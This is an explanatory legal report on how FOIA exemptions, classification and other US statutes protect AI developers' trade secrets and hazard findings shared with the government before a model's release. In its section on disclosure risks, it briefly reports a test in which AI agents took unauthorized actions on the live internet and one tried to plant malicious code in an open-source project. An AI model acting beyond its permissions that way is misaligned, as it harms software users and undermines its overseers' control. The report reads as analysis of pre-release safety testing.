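# Confidentiality and legal protection for information shared with governments before an AI model is released

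## What do developers share before release, and how could it hurt them?

Pre-release consultation means showing a government a new AI model, or information about it, before its public release. Some jurisdictions require parts of it. The US federal government asks for it, and most of the leading American developers take part. Officials get time to learn what a model can do and to warn the people it might endanger. The developer gets outside testers, some of whom can draw on classified knowledge. But the developer has to share trade secrets, commercial plans, and evidence of how people could misuse its product, all of which it would normally keep confidential.

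A hazard finding is evidence that a model can help cause serious harm. A typical one shows the model discovering exploitable flaws in software or helping with a step in building a weapon. Such findings became urgent for Washington in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Developers have regularly introduced models with similar abilities since then, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). When a finding describes a software flaw, the people who maintain the software need it to fix the problem, but a criminal could use it as instructions, and a plaintiff's lawyer could present it as proof that the company knew of the danger.

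### What a developer hands over

Developers mainly share access to the model. Testers may use it over a connection, as a customer would, or run their own copy from the weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Either way, they often test a version that the public will never see. Commercial models have safeguards, meaning training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model can do. Developers therefore frequently supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

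Along with the model, developers share documents such as their own test results, which contain most of the hazard findings, and a description of the safeguards. The description helps government testers decide where to look for weaknesses, and it would help anyone else who obtained it do the same.

Discussions with governments can include release dates and customer lists because officials may want a say in who gets a powerful model first. A source told Axios that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small set of government-approved partners (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Officials need to know who the partners are to approve them, and a staged rollout involves release dates.

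Training methods are the least certain of the things developers might share. Neither NIST's announcement nor the executive order that governs the newer US program mentions them, so we can't assume that developers routinely disclose them. But a developer would find it hard to explain where a dangerous skill came from, or why its attempt to remove the skill failed, without discussing how it trained the model.

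### The US channels

The older channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which is in the Commerce Department. CAISI signs voluntary testing agreements with each developer separately. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements by August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The agreements let the government evaluate a model before and after release, in classified settings if needed. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

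Confidentiality depends largely on how many people have access to the information. Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which NIST describes as a standing group of experts from several agencies. A developer that signs with one office should therefore expect other offices to see at least some of what it shares. The announcement gives no confidentiality terms.

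President Trump created the newer channel on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities," set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help select the trusted partners, the organizations that get to use the model before its general release. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't look up whether its model qualifies. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that a developer with a strong model should expect to have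 to ask.

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", a group the order does not define. If the developer gave those partners the model two weeks before the public, the government's access could begin 44 days before the public launch. A draft had envisaged up to 90 days before public release, but the White House shortened the period after industry representatives argued that it would slow their products down, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

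All of this is voluntary on paper. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a White House official said in July that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the release of GPT-5.6. But in June, according to the same story, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced both off the market. After that, developers may not feel very free to decline a meeting. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, goes further and calls the whole arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

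### One clause on confidentiality

The order addresses the developer's secrets in a single phrase, which requires any access the government gets to come with "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". By itself, this phrase gives developers little legal protection, although it sounds broad and a careful agency could build solid protection on it.

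The order lets the agencies decide what is "appropriate". The clause is also in the provision on access to models, and the neighboring provisions, on finding out whether a model qualifies and on choosing trusted partners, have no equivalent. Read literally, the clause covers the model while the government is using it, but it's doubtful whether it covers a written hazard report, a release schedule or a list of customers.

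The order also does not mention the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal agencies' records, and contains no exemption from it. Congress wrote FOIA's nine exemptions, and a president cannot add another by order, though he can have material classified, which FOIA exempts. The Federal Register text gives developers no immunity from regulators or private plaintiffs. Section 5(b) requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so the ordinary disclosure rules still apply. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If an official broke the confidentiality clause, the developer would therefore need a contract or another law as the basis for a lawsuit.

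The agencies seem to have put some substance behind the phrase. At a White House meeting with companies on August 4, officials presented a framework with limits on which employees may use a model during the 30 days, high-security storage and detailed logs of who opens the model, people briefed on the meeting told Axios for its *Scoop* on the framework. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. At the meeting, officials also encouraged companies to bring models close to their final form rather than early versions, which helps confidentiality because a nearly finished model reveals less about ongoing research. It is hard for outsiders to judge how binding the framework is because the White House has not published it, though the order does not make it classified, as Axios noted in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

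### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

The framework that officials presented in August left out open models. Axios reported that it defined a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly explaining either criterion, and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wants the whole world to adopt American open-source AI.

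The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Officials told the companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on US media, added that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. By August 13 the White House was preparing to include powerful open models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). None of these reports establishes that the rule changed. In mid-October Conner still listed which models the framework covers among the questions left open by its secrecy. The exclusion is best treated as the last reported position, with some doubt about whether it still holds.

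Because open-weight developers are excluded from the framework, the order's one phrase on confidentiality does not cover them. They can still go to CAISI, since NIST's announcement does not limit the testing agreements to closed models, but their protection then depends on the agreement's terms and on general law.

How long information needs protection also depends on whether the developer plans to release its weights. A closed developer wants to keep its weights secret for as long as they have value, while an open-weight developer needs to do so only until release day. An open-weight developer can still keep its training data, code and training procedure secret after release, and those may be what keeps it ahead of its rivals. Findings about a model's hazards also stay sensitive after an open release, and arguably become more so. The developer of a closed model can respond to a leaked finding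 by tightening its filters or blocking users, but anyone who reads a leaked report on an open model can try what it describes on a copy they already have. Other people could eventually find the same hazards by running their own tests, so secrecy mainly gives defenders time they need.

### Five ways it could go wrong

Some of the harms to developers described below benefit other people. Public records let outsiders check on the government, and lawsuits compensate the injured. Developers' fear of disclosure and lawsuits still affects their incentives, whether or not that fear is justified.

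The most familiar risk is public disclosure. FOIA does not cover a company's own files, but it may cover copies held by an agency, and competitors can file requests as easily as journalists. Testers also sometimes publish their findings. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, and that one had tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, as Nextgov reported. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but few companies would want that publicity.

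Information can leak from government without any legal process. An evaluator could take a job with a rival, a contractor could copy a file, or a foreign intelligence service could break into an agency's network. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Both US channels give access to multiple agencies, and trusted partners add more people. Logs of the kind described in August make a leaker easier to catch, but they can't make leaked information secret again.

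Regulators could also use what a developer shares against it. America's AI Action Plan, the White House's 2025 policy program, urged them to "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI systems, and Claims Journal (2026) said CAISI's wider testing might lead to new enforcement. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also barred foreigners from Anthropic's models. This doesn't show that test results led to the ban, but it is a reason a company's lawyers might want to know, before the company shares anything, who else in the department will read it.

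In a private lawsuit, what a developer told the government could be used to prove that it knew about a danger. Suppose that criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital sues the developer. American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, so the hospital might obtain the developer's internal tests even if the developer had never spoken to any official. Consultation adds a dated record that the company thought the danger serious enough to report, and the hospital could look for that record in the government's files as well as the company's. The same record may help the defense, because a company that warned the government looks more careful than one that kept quiet. Whether it helps or hurts probably depends on what the company did after giving the warning.

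Consultation can also expose developers to antitrust claims because it can bring competitors together. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and developers that agree on a common release date, or decide jointly which customers get early access, could look like a cartel even if their only motive is safety. A company that tells only the government its plans has made no agreement with a rival. The risk arises if those plans reach other developers, through officials or a shared scheme for trusted partners, and those developers adjust their own plans.

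### An example with five items

How much protection a developer has depends heavily on what it shares. Take a developer that plans to publish the weights of a powerful model in 30 days and gives the government the following:

1. the weights of the unreleased model;
2. the training method, which it does not intend to publish;
3. a report of a flaw that the model found in widely used software, whose maintainers have not yet patched it;
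4. a biology-risk assessment, which records how far the model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen;
5. the release date, with a list of defenders who will receive early access.

The weights need protection for 30 days. If they leak on day ten, the company loses some of its lead and the defenders lose most of theirs. The training method could stay valuable for years, and it is what a competitor would most like to read.

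The flaw report has to reach the software's maintainers quickly without reaching attackers, so keeping it secret from everyone would defeat its purpose. It might also go to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration launched in July under the same order, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The report becomes less sensitive once users install the patch. Biological risks can't be patched this way, so the risk assessment may never become safe to publish. The executive order's benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so even a closed developer would have trouble bringing the risk assessment under the confidentiality clause.

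The release date is sensitive only until the model is released, but the list of defenders stays sensitive afterward because it reveals commercial relationships and shows an attacker which organizations had early access and which did not. The list is also the item most likely to raise antitrust questions, particularly if other developers helped draw it up.

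## Does the trade-secret exemption keep a developer's submissions from the public?

Exemption 4 protects a developer's training method well but its hazard findings much less well. It covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. "Privileged" mostly means exchanges between a company and its lawyers, so disputes are usually about the other terms.

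When an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue, and the agency has to prove that the exemption applies. It usually does so with sworn statements and a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency has to release the rest if it can reasonably separate them. The leading cases are about beef, raisins, airbags and execution drugs, so any claim about how the exemption applies to AI models is an argument by analogy.

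### Trade secrets

In ordinary business law, a trade secret can be almost any confidential information that gives a company an edge over competitors. FOIA's definition is narrower. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that decides many FOIA cases, set it in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983). According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the information must be a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device. The business must use it to make or process goods, and it must result from innovation or substantial effort.

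A trade secret must also relate directly to production. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit refused to treat the physical and performance characteristics of airbags as trade secrets, because they described the finished product rather than how manufacturers made it.

A federal district judge in Washington applied the same distinction in *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (August 2026). Tyson Foods had asked the Agriculture Department to approve a label saying that its Brazen Beef came with 10% less greenhouse gas. An environmental group requested the supporting documents, and the agency withheld Tyson's method for counting emissions and a table of emissions sources. The group argued that these documents measured only the beef's effect on the climate. The judge disagreed, because the table showed where in the production process suppliers could cut emissions, and Tyson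 could not make the product without it. He contrasted the table with data about a finished product's efficacy or safety.

A method for training a model easily fits this definition, but a hazard finding usually doesn't, because it describes what the finished model can do. A developer that uses its hazard tests to decide what to train next could rely on Tyson's argument to claim that testing is part of production, but it would need to show this in detail.

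### Is a hazard finding "commercial"?

Two recent appeals decisions read the word "commercial" strictly. In *CREW v. DOJ*, a watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, had asked for records of the Bureau of Prisons' purchases of pentobarbital, a drug it bought for executions. The Bureau withheld the suppliers' names, arguing that they would lose business because of public anger. Judge Pillard (2023), writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that information must be commercial "in and of itself", and that it doesn't become commercial just because disclosing it would hurt a business. Otherwise an agency and its contractor could hide information because the public cared about it. The court left open the possibility that names could qualify, and sent the case back for more evidence.

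The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, followed two years later. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, Judge Johnstone (2025) wrote that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Reports on the makeup of federal contractors' workforces failed this test. A security company's headcount, for example, only indirectly indicates how many hours of guarding it can sell.

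These rulings are a problem for a developer whose main fear is that a hazard finding will drive customers away or attract lawsuits. But both opinions support a better argument, that safety information about a product can itself be commercial. Pillard counted a firm's data on its product's "favorable or unfavorable attributes" as commercial. The 1983 decision that narrowed the definition of a trade secret also held that safety data on medical devices was commercial, since the manufacturers needed it to get their products approved for sale. Johnstone listed records of products' health and safety among the kinds of information that courts accept as commercial. A developer's report on the dangers of a model it sells looks much like these records and data.

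The argument gets weaker as the finding moves away from anything the developer sells. Courts do not automatically exclude nonprofits, because the test is whether the information is commercial, not whether its owner is tax-exempt. But the D.C. Circuit has refused to treat either owl-sighting data or a noncommercial scientist's research designs as commercial. A requester could argue that an open-weight model is given away and that a report on it describes no exchange for profit. A company that also sells access to the model can answer that argument, but a university team might not be able to.

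Courts might or might not treat descriptions of internal safety procedures as commercial. In 2021 one federal court accepted that reports on a bank's compliance with sanctions and money-laundering rules were commercial. Another refused to treat Volkswagen's compliance program as commercial because the government had not shown that it was closely connected to information such as sales or profits.

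### Who owns the government's test results?

Government testing creates a separate problem because Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a "person", which under FOIA includes a corporation but not a federal agency. Information that an agency generates itself therefore falls outside the exemption. The clearest example is *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969), in which government staff had used their own expertise and equipment to test hearing aids supplied from outside. A federal court in New York decided that the agency had not obtained the resulting data from a person. A CAISI evaluation has much the same structure, with a model in place of the hearing aids.

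Although the agency lost its Exemption 4 argument in that case, the court still declined to order the release of the comparative scores and scoring schemes, and Consumers Union appealed, according to Judge Anderson's appeals opinion.

Later cases are more favorable to companies. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that an agency had obtained information from a raisin processor when government inspectors visited its plant and took notes on the raisins' weight, color, sugar content and other qualities.

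The D.C. Circuit went further in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023), where it let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withhold the agency's own comments because releasing them unredacted would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. The FAA had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people, and a passenger group asked for the documents behind the decision to let the modified plane fly again, including those comments. The group argued that an agency's own analysis, or a substantial reworking of the company's information, should not be protected. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the court answered that these standards "appear nowhere in the statute".

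Other courts may disagree. In *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, Judge Larsen (2026) wrote for the Sixth Circuit that information might stop being exempt once an agency has "substantially reformulated" it. FOIA lets requesters sue in Washington, D.C., or in their home district, so someone who wants CAISI's test results has some choice of court.

How much of a CAISI report is exempt probably depends on what a reader could infer from it. A passage that explains how a safeguard works, or repeats the developer's own results, should be exempt. A statement that the model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks reveals less, so the case for exempting it is weaker. The developer could argue that the number is a confidential fact about an unreleased product, like the inspectors' measurements of raisins. That argument is decent before release but poor afterward, when anyone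 with access to the same version can measure the same thing.

### What counts as confidential

For 45 years, a company that wanted its information kept secret often had to show that disclosure would cause harm. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), information was confidential if disclosing it would make such information harder for the government to get in future, or would cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the court limited this test to information companies had to submit. Information they volunteered was confidential if they would not customarily release it to the public.

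The Supreme Court discarded the *National Parks* test, by six votes to three, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked how much individual grocery stores took in from food stamps. The Court consulted dictionaries from around 1966, when Congress passed FOIA, and found that they defined "confidential" as private or secret, without mentioning competitive harm. It concluded that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

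The owner always has to keep the information private. The Court did not decide whether the government must also give an assurance of privacy, because the Agriculture Department had clearly given one. The question is still open seven years later. The Sixth Circuit avoided it in May 2026 because the agency in that case had signed confidentiality agreements. In the Tyson case, the judge noted that courts in Washington do not require an assurance when a company submits information voluntarily.

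The government's advice is fairly generous to submitters. In its training slides, *Exemption 4*, the Department of Justice tells officials to ask first whether the submitter keeps the information private, and then whether the government expressly or implicitly promised to do the same. If the government made no promise, officials ask whether it had indicated that it would publish the information. If it had not, the information remains confidential.

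A developer that consults voluntarily is therefore in a good position, at least with the federal government. The promise of "nondisclosure requirements" in Executive Order 14409 should help when the government gets access to covered frontier models, and a CAISI agreement could contain a stronger promise. But wording that warns of possible disclosure could weaken the developer's position. In 2021 a federal court in California decided that a loan application's references to FOIA and the Privacy Act warned applicants that the government might disclose their information. A developer should check any form or agreement for such warnings before signing it.

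A general promise of transparency weakens a claim to the exemption less than a commitment to release specific documents. *Court opinion issued June 30, 2023* (Blutstein, 2023) reports that the FAA and Boeing had both promised to be transparent about the 737 MAX, but the court found that neither had committed to releasing the disputed documents. This should reassure AI companies that have made broad public commitments to transparency.

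Sharing information with a limited group doesn't destroy confidentiality either. The Sixth Circuit accepted that two industry groups, with eight and sixteen corporate members, had kept their lawyers' advice private under confidentiality rules. It treated an earlier case as different because the information there had gone to 265,000 families. Trusted partners who sign nondisclosure agreements look much more like the industry groups than like those families.

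*Narrowing FOIA’s Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, criticizes the 2019 decision for making it easier for companies to hide damaging information about health risks and failures of government oversight. This criticism applies to records such as a developer's unpublished hazard findings.

### The foreseeable-harm rule

Under the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. This brings back part of the inquiry into harm that the Supreme Court removed from the definition of "confidential".

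Courts differ on what kind of harm an agency must foresee before it can withhold information under Exemption 4. In 2022, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *Seife v. FDA* that the exemption protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so the agency must foresee harm to those. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out that the harm does not need to be "substantial". The district court in Washington has also considered whether disclosure would discourage other companies from submitting similar information. In 2019, a federal judge in California applied a much easier test, under which the harm requirement adds almost nothing, by ruling that disclosure harms the protected interest simply by making private information public.

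In the 2026 decisions, judges checked for harm document by document. In the Sixth Circuit case, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had withheld records that came from a law firm that ran industry groups. The court protected the firm's legal advice and client lists because competitors could use them. It also protected a lapsed insurance policy because the insurer's assessment of the risks was still useful. But it rejected the withholding of emails about scheduling a meeting and choosing a group's name, because nobody had explained how releasing them would hurt the firm.

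In the Tyson case, the company had agreed in a separate settlement to limit its climate claims for five years. The judge still foresaw harm, because a competitor could copy the production process without paying for the research. An agency that offers no evidence at all is likely to have trouble justifying its decision to withhold records. For that reason, a court refused to rule for the Food and Drug Administration on records about the drug Levaquin in a case brought by the group Freedom Watch (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*).

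The rule fits hazard findings poorly, because the best reason to keep a finding secret is that criminals could use it, and their victims' losses are not commercial harm to the developer. Pillard noted that Exemption 4, unlike the exemption for law enforcement records, does not refer to the government's interests either. The developer would have a stronger argument that the report would help competitors, for instance by showing them which safeguards worked. An agency could add that disclosure would discourage developers from cooperating, a plausible concern for a voluntary testing program. The Sixth Circuit, quoting the Supreme Court, counted companies' willingness to cooperate among the interests behind the exemption, but a court that follows *Seife* closely might give that argument less weight.

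### From marking a document to suing the agency

Before anyone files a request, a developer should protect its submissions by marking the confidential parts, limiting access to them inside the company, and requiring outsiders to sign nondisclosure agreements. Courts treat these steps as evidence that a company keeps the information private, though a confidentiality marking alone is not conclusive.

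Under Executive Order 12,600 of 1987 and the agencies' own regulations, an agency that receives a request notifies the submitter and gives it a chance to object. A submitter that ignores the notice risks having its records released. In the workforce case, the Labor Department released the reports of every contractor that did not object, and at first withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that did.

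The objection should explain how the company has kept the information private and what assurances the government gave, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*. It no longer has to predict substantial competitive harm, but leaving harm out would be unwise because of the 2016 act. Sworn statements also matter, because courts have rejected unsworn objections as hearsay. Affidavits from Tyson's managers largely decided the beef case, whereas the Bureau of Prisons offered no statements from its drug suppliers.

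If the agency then decides to release the information, the submitter can bring a "reverse-FOIA" suit, which asks a court to block the release. The Supreme Court allowed such suits in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), after the government decided to release records that the carmaker had submitted. The suits rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agency decisions. The submitter has to sue before the release, because a court can't make a published document secret again.

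A FOIA exemption normally allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. However, the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, bars federal employees from disclosing a company's trade secrets, processes, operations and certain financial data unless the law authorizes it. The Justice Department says the act has in effect stopped agencies from choosing to release material covered by Exemption 4. The act does not protect information that falls outside the exemption, because FOIA itself authorizes its release.

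The reach of the Trade Secrets Act is now less clear. The D.C. Circuit used to hold that the act covered at least everything in Exemption 4, but the Supreme Court widened the exemption in 2019 and may not have widened the act with it. The act's reach could matter a great deal because the 2016 rule requires no showing of harm when another law prohibits disclosure. If the act counts as such a law, agencies could often withhold information without showing harm. The Ninth Circuit left this issue undecided in 2025.

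### How the five items fare

For the developer that plans to publish its weights in 30 days, the training method is the best protected of the five items. It is a secret process for making a product, and a competitor who read it would save the cost of the research, the harm the judge accepted in Tyson's case. It doesn't matter much if the method builds on published techniques, since Tyson had also adapted public ones.

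The weights should also be protected from disclosure until the developer publishes them. They are the product itself, not a description of how it performs, and the Justice Department's slides list software among the places where trade secrets may be found. If a court disagreed, the weights would probably still be confidential commercial information. Larsen wrote that if anything is commercial, "it is the objects of commerce themselves". A requester might point out that this developer customarily publishes its weights, but keeping them private before publication should be enough to make them confidential. If officials test the model only remotely, the agency may have no copy to release.

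Slow litigation also helps. The environmental group asked for Tyson's documents in July 2023 and got its ruling in August 2026. A requester who had to sue for the weights could download them long before a judge ruled.

The release date is commercial information, because courts accept information that forecasts a company's sales, but there is nothing left to protect after the launch. It is less clear whether the list of defenders is commercial. Courts have long protected customer lists, and the Sixth Circuit did so again in 2026, but defenders who get free early access may not be customers. In 2015 a court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security program because disclosure "could have a commercial or financial impact" on them. Since the pentobarbital decision, courts in Washington no longer accept that reason by itself. If officials suggested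 some of the defenders, a requester could also argue that those names came from the government.

The flaw report describes someone else's software. Exemption 4 could still protect it, since the exemption can cover information about a third party's business, and a flaw in a commercial product is an unfavorable attribute of something a company sells. The argument is much weaker for free software that volunteers maintain. In both cases, the software's users stand to lose the most from disclosure, and an agency could have difficulty explaining how disclosure would harm the AI developer.

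The biology-risk assessment more clearly counts as "commercial" because it is the developer's evaluation of its own product, much like the safety data on medical devices. It is also confidential, except for any parts the company has already published. People want it kept secret because it might help someone make a pathogen, but Exemption 4 again does not recognize that kind of harm. The developer and the agency would have to argue that disclosure would reduce the developer's competitive advantage or discourage voluntary submissions, which seems a strange way to defend such a document. If government scientists repeated the assessment themselves, the hearing-aid problem would apply to their version too. A careful agency would look for another exemption to cover both versions.

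## Which other secrecy rules could cover hazard findings?

FOIA does not exempt information simply because it is dangerous. Agencies used to withhold such information under Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, but the Supreme Court stopped them in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). The Navy had refused to release maps showing how far explosions at a weapons depot in Washington State would reach. The Court held that Exemption 2 covers only matters such as hiring and employee relations. It pointed the Navy to the exemptions for classified information, for information that another statute protects, and for law enforcement records.

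An agency that wants to withhold a hazard finding has the same three options, plus Exemption 5, which covers the government's internal discussions. How well they work depends mostly on who wrote the finding and which agency holds it.

### Classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Obama's Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must also belong to a category listed in the order. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. Officials should not classify information if they have "significant doubt" about the need, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption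 1*, part of a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

Many hazard findings would fit the listed categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and vulnerabilities in systems that matter to national security. The ownership condition is harder to meet, because a report that a developer's employees wrote about its own model, at its own expense, belongs to the developer. Giving an agency a copy doesn't clearly put the information under government control, because the order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access, and no agency originated the report. Officials could argue that a testing agreement gave them this authority, or that the developer wrote the report for the government. Either argument would be stronger if the agreement had stated it in advance.

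The government's own test results don't have this problem, because the government produces them when officials run their classified benchmark on a model. Exemption 4 works the opposite way, protecting a developer's own report better than the government's.

Courts rarely overrule officials on whether disclosure would damage national security. Officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part and they review each document separately. In October 2026 the White House claimed Exemption 1, among others, for the testing framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

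But classification makes a finding hard to use. A volunteer who maintains free software probably has no security clearance, so officials would have to declassify the details of a flaw before the volunteer could fix it. Similarly, a developer that receives classified test results can't share them with its engineers who lack clearances. Classifying the agency's copy of a report also doesn't generally stop the developer from publishing what it discovered independently.

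### Statutes that forbid disclosure

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute protects. The statute must set particular criteria for withholding information, identify the types of information to withhold, or leave the agency no discretion to release it. A statute passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 specifically.

A developer has two reasons to prefer this exemption to Exemption 4. The information doesn't have to be commercial, unless the other statute requires it, and the foreseeable-harm rule doesn't apply.

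The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the statutes that courts have accepted. The July edition does not include CISA 2015, which the White House cited in October as a reason to withhold its framework. It also has no entries from Title 6 of the US Code, which contains the main homeland security laws. Courts have not necessarily rejected these statutes, because the list also omits any statute that no court has considered. But an agency that relies on one of them can't cite a listed ruling in its favor.

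#### Critical infrastructure information

Another Title 6 law missing from the list is the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which encourages companies to tell the government about weaknesses in systems such as power grids and hospitals. Its absence matters little because Section 673 of the U.S. Code (2024) expressly exempts this information from FOIA, and the Justice Department's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003) treated the Act as an Exemption 3 statute from the beginning.

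The conditions are more of an obstacle. The information must concern the security of critical infrastructure, and the company must submit it voluntarily to a "covered Federal agency", which means the Department of Homeland Security. Giving a report to CAISI or the National Security Agency doesn't qualify, because neither is part of that department. The company must also mark the report with a statement that it expects protection under the act. If it shares the information orally, it must send that statement in writing within a reasonable time.

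If a company meets these conditions, the act exempts its information from FOIA and protects its identity. The act also stops state and local governments that receive the information from releasing it under their own public records laws. If the company submitted the information in good faith, agencies and private parties can't use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired.

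The act still allows officials to use the information in criminal investigations and to share it with Congress. It doesn't affect information that someone obtains in another way. A hospital that sued over a cyberattack, for instance, could still demand the developer's own records. The act also gives the developer no right to sue if an official breaks the rules.

The act also does not treat information as voluntary if a company submits it as a basis for a licensing decision or during a regulatory proceeding. This limit could matter if pre-release consultation becomes less voluntary. Executive Order 14409's ban on mandatory licensing should help developers, but a requester could challenge the protection by arguing, as Conner does, that the arrangement is licensing in practice.

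#### Laws for nuclear, biological and other information

Several statutes on the Justice Department's list come close to covering hazard findings. One, the National Construction Safety Team Act, lets NIST, CAISI's parent agency, withhold information if its release "might jeopardize public safety", but this power applies only to NIST's investigations of building failures. In 2011, a court upheld NIST's use of it to withhold data from computer models of the collapse of 7 World Trade Center on September 11, 2001.

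The list also includes a bioterrorism law that protects certain information about biological agents and toxins, such as laboratories' registrations and security measures, so an assessment of how an AI model could help someone make a pathogen would not normally qualify. Nuclear findings are much better protected. The Atomic Energy Act covers "Restricted Data" about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, and the government's position is that this includes data private companies produce without government help.

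A developer that applied for an export license could rely on another recognized statute, which protects information about license applications. The statute may be useful after the Commerce Department's restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, but it wouldn't automatically protect the same information if the developer gave it to CAISI for testing.

The National Security Agency Act may give the broadest protection. It covers information about the agency's functions and activities. After hackers attacked Google, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked for communications between Google and the National Security Agency. In 2012, the D.C. Circuit held that the Act let the agency refuse to say whether it had any, including unsolicited messages from Google. The court reasoned that companies might hesitate to contact the agency if FOIA could expose their messages.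 A developer that reports a software flaw to the agency could make a similar argument.

#### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president demand information from companies. Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing that information if the president considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. The president can override this protection by finding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense.

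Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would suit hazard findings well because the information it protects doesn't have to be commercial. But it protects only information that the government obtains under section 705. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the act that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Developers now share information voluntarily, so section 705(d) probably doesn't apply unless officials invoke the act again.

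The Justice Department's list includes the Defense Production Act only for a different provision, on the review of foreign investments, so it doesn't settle whether section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3. An agency would have to persuade a court that the president's power to override secrecy does not leave too much discretion.

### Do CAISI's agreements count as cooperative research?

The Federal Technology Transfer Act has a secrecy rule that could solve the hearing-aid problem, which is that Exemption 4 doesn't cover the results of the government's own tests. The rule applies to cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) between a federal laboratory and an outside partner.

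The first part of the rule, section 3710a(c)(7)(A), forbids agencies from disclosing a partner's trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The second part, section 3710a(c)(7)(B), lets the agency protect results from the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential commercial information had they come from the partner. A court would therefore treat the government's test results as if the developer had supplied them.

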